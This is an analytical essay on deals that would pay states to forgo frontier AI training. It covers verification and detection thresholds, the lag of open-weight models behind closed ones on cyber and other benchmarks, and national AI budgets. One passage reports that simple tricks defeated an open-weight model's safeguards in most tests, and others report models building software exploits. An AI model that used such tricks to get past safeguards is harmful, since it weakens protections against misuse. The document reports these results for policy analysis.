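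Governments want some of these checks for other reasons. According to Fudan University, American export controls already require detailed scrutiny of chip buyers. Bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require controlled chips to verify their location. Baker and colleagues note that some security features are already common in AI chips because they protect against cyberattacks. They also suggest that chipmakers could sell to more countries if exporters could verify how buyers used the chips. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, to keep later cooperation possible.

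M should include only the additional cost of checking the recipient's promise, so checks that also serve other purposes could make it worthwhile to verify deals that otherwise look too small. Some cost would remain, because a chip's reported location does not show what it is computing, and a customs official who approves a chip sale does not monitor later training.

### What a violator could gain during a halt

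The analysis so far limits a secret project's potential gain to today's gap between frontier and open-weight models. That is reasonable if one state accepts payment while everyone else keeps training and publishing, because the frontier keeps advancing and open-weight models keep catching up. If many states halt together, both stop advancing, and a violator's lead can grow far beyond today's gap.

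Suppose the rich state joins such a halt when open-weight models are five months behind, then trains in secret at half the frontier's old pace. It reaches the frozen frontier after ten months. After two years it is seven months ahead of the best permitted model and twelve months ahead of the open-weight models. If each month of that twelve-month lead is worth $1 billion, the state gains $12 billion instead of $1 billion. With a payment of $1 billion and other penalties of $9 billion, the required chance of detection rises from 0.09 to 0.55.

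If the halt let developers keep publishing models up to the frozen limit, open-weight models would eventually match the best permitted models. Benchmarks would then show no gap between them, even while a secret programme was extending its lead over both.

Cheating also gets faster the longer a halt lasts, because the world keeps making chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. The follower needs twelve months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheats from the first day, but only 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two. The less time the other side has to react, the more intensive its monitoring must be. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than either country is willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

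If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the halt becomes safer and more valuable to each, and the agreement can last 25.5 months. Gan suggests that the inspectors who check the halt could also check the research at little extra cost.

A halt is harder to verify in a close race between states with similar resources. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these figures show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

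A violator's potential lead depends on how much computing power it could hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the United States and China could track 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI. In *Additional research for Plan A*, however, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

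Violations are also less worrying in Gan's model because a follower that passes the frozen frontier has nobody left to learn from. On its own, it advances at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability. Even if the follower cheats throughout a 36-month halt, the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. The violator's lead is therefore most worrying when a state can hide a lot of computing power and do original research. Few of the states a payer might hope to buy off can do both, although this is an inference.

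*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligence might need almost no enforcement. If racing to build it is self-defeating, a rational state would not want to cheat, and G is zero or negative. The model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly implies that if catastrophe is likely enough, cheating isn't worthwhile however likely a state is to win. But the paper calls this unrealistic, because a state that was almost sure to win could give up some of its advantage to make its system safer, until cheating became attractive again. A halt would give a secret project this opportunity, because no rival would be forcing it to hurry.

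### Catching the violations that matter in time

Arms control negotiators have often settled for less than perfect detection. "Effective verification" requires only that a state detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished collecting information from judging how significant any cheating was and having countermeasures ready in time.

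Whether a violation by a paid state is significant depends on what the payer fears. A payer worried about the recipient's capabilities can overlook a secret model two months ahead of open-weight models if they will soon match it. If the payer fears accidents in training, every secret frontier project is significant, however small its lead. The payers who gain the most from restraint when the gap is small, those with a large B0, therefore need the strictest checks.

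The speed of detection also matters. Avenhaus models a violator whose gain grows until detection, when it pays a fixed penalty. Suppose the rich state's secret project during the halt gains $0.5 billion a month, and detection costs it $10 billion in lost payments and other penalties. The project must then stay hidden for more than 20 months to profit. Even yearly inspections would deter it if they were certain to find it before then. But the project reaches the frozen frontier after ten months, so a payer that wants time to respond must detect it sooner than that. If only one state is paid and all others keep training, the gap caps the total gain at about $1 billion, so detection is less urgent.

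Researchers call the deadline for detecting a violation the critical time, a concept that *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduced into inspection games. The critical time changes during a halt. In Gan's example, detecting a violation ten months after it began is soon enough if it began on the first day of the halt, but too late if it began a year in.

Parties can also disagree about what counts as "significant". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, disputed the assumption that secret Soviet advantages were too small to matter. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25, a missile it considered a breach of the SALT II arms treaty. Parties to an AI agreement could reduce such disputes by agreeing beforehand how many months of lead would count as significant, but they would still have to estimate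 the capabilities of any hidden model.

### Shallow promises and intrusive inspections

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and have done so with little enforcement, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. States often comply because a treaty asks for little more than they would have done without it. Deeper agreements, which require a real change of behaviour, need more enforcement.

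When the gap is small, a promise not to train is shallow, so light checks may well suffice and compliance will probably be good. That record would not be evidence that the same checks could support a deeper agreement. The promise could also become deep without any change to its wording. Suppose the rich state signs at a gap of five months, in return for $1 billion and at the risk of $9 billion in other penalties. If open-weight developers then stop publishing and the gap grows to 24 months, the state's forgone value increases to $20 billion and the required chance of detection rises from 0.09 to 0.67.

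According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology that Plan A needs would take one to two years to get ready. The best argument for building a verification system while the gap is small is therefore that the gap may widen before a payer could improve its checks.

Inspections can also threaten the recipient's security, a danger that Gan's monitoring costs do not include. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main impediment to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. That danger does not shrink with the gap, because the inspected data centre may also serve the army or the intelligence services. If the rich state put the cost of this exposure at $2 billion, the smallest payment it would accept at a five-month gap would rise from $1 billion to $3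 billion. That would use up the payer's entire gain from restraint, even if the inspections themselves were free.

A small gap reduces how much inspectors need to see. If a 0.09 chance of detection is enough, the payer might rely on chip sales records, whistleblowers and its own intelligence agencies, without entering the recipient's data centres. If the chance must be 0.5 or more, it would probably have to go inside. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt most of a non-training state's computing. Such a state also has no frontier model for inspectors to steal. The United States and China would risk such theft in a mutual halt, because their data centres hold the models that each would most like to take from the other.

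## Benchmark measurements of the gap

Using invented figures, the rich state's bargain breaks even when open-weight models trail closed ones by seven months. Measurements of the real gap range from zero to about ten months, so some fall below the break-even point and others above it. Most of the spread comes from which tasks the testers chose and how they calculated the gap.

### How to calculate a lag

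A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An open-weight model's lag on a benchmark is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that places old and new models on a common scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

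The 64-day figure is the gap in the strict sense, which is the lag at release. The 93-day figure is how far behind a user is on a particular date, and it grows by one day every day until the next strong open release. Suppose each new open-weight leader arrives 64 days behind and stays in the lead for 120 days. Its users would be 64 days behind at first, 184 days behind at the end and 124 days behind on average. A state that relies on open weights would face the average lag over time, which in this example is almost twice the lag at release.

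Neither figure covers the best closed model. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368, which no open-weight model had matched. The lag for that score will be known only when an open-weight model matches it, so a slowdown in open-weight progress would take time to show up in lags at release.

The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. A government that refused to use Chinese models would therefore have a fallback about three months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

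A small error in a model's benchmark score can change its estimated lag by months. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0. Matching Kimi K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, the time between their releases. If Kimi K2.6's true score were two points lower, the match would be GPT-5 and the lag would be eight and a half months. If it were three points higher, the match would be Claude Opus 4.6 and the lag would be two and a half months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes all three cases.

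Averaging over several releases removes some of this noise. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about seven points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months, or eight points, since January 2026, and described the gap as slightly larger than before. The months are easier to compare than the points because the scale shifted between the two editions. GPT-5 was about six points above OpenAI's earlier o3 in the first edition and less than three points above it in the second.

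### Familiar tests flatter open-weight models

A developer can train a model on public test questions, either deliberately or because the questions and answers turn up in the training data. The model's score then rises faster than its ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tries to avoid this by adding non-public tests and choosing its tests before it knows the results.

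Outside evaluations and developers' own results can give very different estimates of the gap. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, performed like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier. It was about two months behind according to the results DeepSeek reported.

CAISI estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. A model's chance of success on a task depends only on θ − δ and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI chooses the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It calculates the lag by comparing abilities, so a model gains little from doing well on tasks that every strong model can do.

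In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed another Chinese open-weight model at the level of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. The table compares GLM-5.2 with the closed GPT-5.5 on four of CAISI's tests.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2, % | GPT-5.5, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 |
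| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: advanced school mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 |

Leakage is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Scores on the mathematics test are so close to the maximum that it can't separate strong models from very strong ones, and PortBench may require a skill that GLM-5.2 lacks.

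An analysis of 17 benchmarks supports the same conclusion with more data. It measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score and an open-weight model crossing the same score, typically at steps of five percentage points. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks in 2026 and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

Some of that difference may be an artefact of the testing. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had some exposure to two of the private tests, which would make their models look better than they are. Still, a government's own work will rarely resemble a published test, so the private results are probably the better guide to what a state would lose by relying on open weights, except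 on routine work.

### One model, several gaps

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But it beat the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work. If the points follow the usual chess rating scale, Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Mozilla cautions that vendors ran most of the tests in its comparison.

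Cyber security has the most detailed measurements, partly because governments worry about it most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier.

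The second kind of test is a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of cyber skills. Together, the tests give a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's cyber skills also matched those of a model four months older.

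AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 had not matched that jump when the British and American institutes jointly tested the model for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked it to build exploits, or working attacks, for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

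On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes did not report a lag in months, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 only on the exploit test.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, may explain this uneven profile. Distillation would fit the pattern if closed models readily write website code but refuse to write exploits, leaving fewer exploits to train on, though that link is an inference.

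Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, soon came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. They work with Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but Epoch also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible because a model can gain a dangerous skill before it can use it as reliably as the first model that had it.

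The gap also appears outside text and code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Averages and trends

An average across skills can hide gaps that are moving in opposite directions. Dborin (June 2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on one general index and found that it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the gap was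 93 days, though on a different index.

The measured gap depends as much on the definition of catching up as on the choice of tests. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. By Raschka's method, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 130 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined a different set of tests and found that R1 still fell short, and that no open-weight model caught up until a revised R1 did in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

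Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and copy it. They find that the catch-up time has halved with each cycle. In the latest cycle, which began with models that could work reliably as software agents, catching up took about five to six months. If they are right about the cycles, a payer that measures the gap just before a jump will underestimate how large it may become during an agreement.

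The evidence on the longer trend is mixed. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch found that the general gap widened slightly. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This evidence does not justify assuming a particular trend in an agreement meant to last for years, even if developers keep publishing weights.

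### What a lag in months leaves out

The difference in ability between closed and open-weight models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Ability can be measured as the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. If this length doubles every d months and open-weight models trail by g months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(g/d) times as long.

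Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which implies that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. For cyber attacks, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* puts both the lag and the recent doubling time at 5.7 months, so closed models handle tasks twice as long. At the slower pace for the whole period since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.5 times as long.

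Even if the ratio stays constant, the difference in hours keeps growing. If closed models can handle three-hour attacks and open-weight models 90-minute ones, the difference is 1.5 hours. After another year at the recent pace, they would handle attacks of about 13 and 6.5 hours, a difference of about 6.5 hours. A month of lag would then correspond to far more ability than it does now, though the hours don't measure what that ability is worth in money.

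CAISI's scale allows a similar conversion. On its tests, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out at about the same time. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and about 61 per cent of the time on one that DeepSeek's model solves one time in ten.

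Performance also depends on how much computing a user devotes to each task. The Decoder reports that giving GPT-5.3 Codex a computing budget five times as large raised the length of cyber tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the recent doubling rate, that equals ten months of progress. If open-weight models respond similarly, a state could make up for much of a lag by using more computing per task, although users of closed models could do the same. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per solved task, against $15 for Opus 4.6, its closed equivalent. A state with few chips is worse off. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

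Published lags also leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the public waited 114 days for the related Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 64 days after the release of Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, the lag from the end of its training would be 178 days.

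A short lead matters more in some fields than in others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders, who according to Fasano and colleagues found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Those few months were valuable because defenders could use them to make repairs. AISI calls this interval "preparation time", a concept much like Toner's "adaptation buffer". In school mathematics, GLM-5.2 and its closed rivals all score above 95 per cent, so the same lead would make almost no difference.

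The measured lag does not account for the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an attacker may get more help from a free model than from a closed one that is months more advanced. British and American testers switched these safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with them on. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models.

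### A range for each purpose

No single number suits every party to a bargain. The ranges below are inferences from the measurements above, and they apply to late 2026.

| What a party wants to know | Reasonable range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What a recipient loses on routine work that resembles public tests | 0 to 4 months | Parity in front-end coding; Epoch's general average |
| What it loses on unfamiliar or long tasks | 6 to 10 months | CAISI's two assessments; private benchmarks |
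| How long defenders have before a cyber capability becomes free | 4 to 7 months | AISI; Barry; GLM-5.3's exploits |
| How far free models trail the best model in existence | 8 to 14 months | A general gap of 4 to 10 months, plus about 4 months before release |

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on an assumed training date for one model.

The choice of row can determine whether the rich state's bargain produces a loss or a surplus. At the same invented prices, the bargain loses $1 billion with a five-month gap, typical of public benchmarks, but yields a $1 billion surplus with a nine-month gap, typical of private ones.

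The payer and the recipient may also care about different kinds of task. Suppose the recipient mainly wants routine software, where the gap is four months, and the payer mainly fears what the state could do on unfamiliar tasks, where the gap is nine months. The recipient would then forgo no value, because the one month it gives up is worth no more than the training cost it saves. The payer would gain $9 billion, leaving a surplus of $6 billion after verification costs. If their concerns were reversed, the bargain would lose $6.5 billion.

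## Spending data on what a state would give up

In the running example, the rich state saves $1 billion by not training. Company accounts and government budgets suggest that this would pay for about one leading training run, that a whole programme costs several times as much, and that very few states were going to attempt one.

### The cost of frontier training

The Oxford Martin School's blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It projects that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. These projections start from estimates for two of the Grok models and assume that costs keep growing at their past rates, 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. The training run figures exclude staff costs.

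Other estimates for 2026 differ widely. The blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by then, while *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of individual training programmes in the hundreds of millions.

Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of the computing that developers use for research and development. Most of it goes to experiments and other preparatory work. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for training and research, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

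Costs have risen steeply since. In its stock market filing, Anthropic reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Not all of this spending would be money saved for a state that abstains. Much of it goes to serving customers, who pay it back. Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was $16.3 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. A state that abstains gives up any such revenue along with the costs. For most states the revenue would probably be small, since even wealthy companies just behind the leaders struggle to find a business case. For example,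 xAI, the company behind Grok, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

A follower can also spend less than a leader. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a state that trained three months behind the frontier would need about 23 per cent less computing for the same result, and one a year behind would need 65 per cent less. It is unclear whether followers also save on experiments. Epoch AI looked at two Chinese developers that publish accounts, and only one fitted that idea.

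Using other people's models costs far less than training frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for running open-weight models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs single-digit millions, and testing models and developing the staff to operate them costs tens of millions a year. A state could probably pay for all of this with less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on training and research computing in 2025.

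### What governments fund

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its June 2026 data, published in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, cover 184 projects, of which 59 per cent build infrastructure such as data centres and 32 per cent build or adapt models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding. Outside the ten largest spenders, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, which would not pay for one leading training run. These totals overstate actual spending because they combine announced plans with money already spent.

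CNAS found 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. According to its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), all the resulting models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

South Korea runs one of the most ambitious programmes. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. The run would have cost $5 million to $8 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. The model has 33 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of GPT-4's total, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The stricter of the proposed treaty limits would forbid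 this run, even though it is not frontier training.

Japan's Noetra project plans a much larger cluster, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Its models are meant for robots and factories, where Japanese companies have data that American developers lack. In July 2026, the European Union opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres. The plan includes up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes investors will add at least €20 billion.

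The United Arab Emirates is the largest spender. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. To get American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt computing campus, it accepted American export terms and limits on cooperation with China. It did not promise to forgo frontier training, and it still publishes its own Falcon models. But the deal shows that a rich state will trade some freedom of action for a secure supply of chips.

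These data are discouraging for additionality. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The earlier example assumed that two of the 20 eligible states would have trained a frontier model without payment, and nothing in the index suggests that the true share is higher. However, intentions are harder to observe than results. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, and the number of projects that train from scratch has roughly doubled every year.

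Giving up frontier training would also save these governments less than one might expect from their budgets. In the first half of 2026, 80 per cent of new projects were for infrastructure, and a country needs data centres to run models whether or not it trains them. A recipient would therefore probably keep building most of what it had planned. That makes the promise easier to accept, but the recipient could later use the hardware to break it.

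### The price of trying together

Several middle powers might reach the frontier together even if none can do so alone. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) breaks down his estimate of $500 billion over four years for a group of democracies. He considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely founders.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | $ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
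| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and some of the items are imprecise. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives they would cost less than $5 billion. The project might produce its first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters opening, and a true frontier model about two years after launch, though Leicht doubts that any of this will happen.

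The Oxford Martin School's blueprint gives no total but is more optimistic, suggesting that countries could start by pooling existing and planned computing centres. The single cluster it projects for 2028 would cost about a twenty-fifth of Leicht's total, largely because Leicht's total covers an entire company that must keep up with American rivals, recruit their staff and survive changes of government.

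Brookings estimates that a joint effort in industrial AI and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is close to Leicht's figure although the aim is narrower. The most plausible European and national funds can supply only tens of billions. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj objects that if anything below $500 billion counts as self-deception, governments may conclude that they should do nothing.

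Paying such a coalition would be very different from paying a single state. The coalition would save about $125 billion a year by abstaining, roughly 0.5 per cent of its founders' combined output. No government has committed money on this scale, so paying the coalition not to start would change almost nothing today. Payment would make more of a difference if the coalition had already ordered the chips, but it could then ask a much higher price.

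### What the savings leave out

A state that never trains large models loses the people who know how. The Oxford Martin School counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as either coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, so many states have researchers they could bring home, but those researchers need something to work on. Leicht adds that hiring from the leading companies is the main way to learn their methods, and that this may soon stop working as the companies keep more of their work secret even from their own staff.

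Training also brings bargaining power. The Oxford Martin School argues that a joint project would give its members more influence in negotiations over AI rules even if it never took the lead. A state paid to forgo training keeps some of this power only while it could still credibly resume, which gets harder as its researchers leave and its cluster ages.

Spending data's largest omission is probably control over supply. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three dangers for a country that buys AI from abroad. Suppliers may raise prices, which the country can resist by keeping several suppliers. They may ration computing when it is scarce, which the country can guard against by using data centres in several places. Or they may cut the country off entirely. A domestic model that trails the frontier helps mainly against a cutoff.

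Open weights already provide part of that insurance. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them, because a foreign government could restrict later releases. Stored copies keep working but fall further behind every month. A domestic training programme would solve that problem only as long as it could get chips, and Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index.

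The option to catch up later is harder to value because matching today's best model gets cheaper every year, while joining the frontier gets more expensive. On the blueprint's projections, a state that waits from 2026 to 2028 would pay six times as much for a leading training run. If it had no big data centre, it would also need time to build one, which Leicht told 80,000 Hours realistically takes 18 to 24 months. A recipient that keeps its data centres therefore keeps much of the option, although it loses the experience of using them for training.

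### Is near-frontier good enough?

Many analysts think that a state gives up little by leaving frontier training to others. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a statement from the British defence think tank RUSI, holds that using AI at scale often matters at least as much as having a slightly more powerful model. It makes an exception for some military uses where milliseconds count. Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" because the models would probably fall behind the leading ones within months.

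A Swiss case supports this view. Switzerland trained the Apertus model from scratch, and it performs below the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models. That Llama model is also open-weight, so the result shows that local adaptation can make up for a modest deficit in ability, but it is little evidence of how adapted models compare with the best closed ones.

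Leicht and the blueprint both argue that small deficits will grow. Leading developers use their best models to write code and run experiments, and if they keep those models to themselves, they improve faster than developers working with older ones. They also earn the revenue that pays for the next model. The blueprint adds that a country running weaker models loses efficiency across its whole economy. In his interview with Reed, Leicht predicts that countries owning frontier AI will keep pulling further ahead while the rest remain customers.

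Cyber security gives each side some support. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model. But they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers can get near-frontier tools whatever a government decides.

The two sides disagree more about the future of AI than about a single middle power. Leicht's case for the $500 billion project includes the argument that smaller, near-frontier programmes are a poor investment, apart from modest benefits such as work with private data. If the United States restricts its best models, a national developer that aims to stay a few months behind can no longer see or copy them. If access stays open, the country would do better to buy the leading models. The Tony Blair Institute warns that failing to use the best systems threatens sovereignty, but it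 also advises leaders not to try to own every model.

This matters for the bargain because the rich state would be giving up a near-frontier programme. If Leicht is right, that programme could be worth little to the state even if the frontier is worth a great deal. The main dispute is then over whether the state can count on access to somebody else's models.

### A balance sheet for one state

Suppose the rich state of forty million people has an output of $2 trillion a year. Its programme would use a cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski price at $3 billion to $5 billion. If the state pays $4 billion and replaces the chips every four years, the cluster costs $1 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.1 billion. Five hundred staff at $2 million each, less than Leicht allows for his main technical staff, add $1 billion. If the state abstains, it avoids these costs but spends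 an extra $0.1 billion a year on running and adapting open-weight models, so it saves a net $2 billion a year.

As before, the state would be three months behind the frontier if it trained its own models and five months behind if it relied on open weights. The value of a month depends on how much AI adds to the economy. If a year of AI progress raises output by 0.6 per cent, or $12 billion, each extra month behind costs the state $1 billion a year, the value assumed in the original example.

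The insurance row assumes a 10 per cent chance each year that new open-weight models are unavailable and the gap is 24 months instead of five. The $0.5 billion for skilled staff and bargaining power combined is a guess. All the figures are illustrative.

| $ billion a year | AI progress adds 0.12% to output each year | Adds 0.6% | Adds 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one month | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Two months of capability given up | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
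| Insurance against losing open-weight models | 0.4 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Skilled staff and bargaining power | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money saved | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Forgone value** | **−0.7** | **2.4** | **18** |
| Forgone value if the state's own model would have been nine months behind | −1.2 | 0 | 6 |

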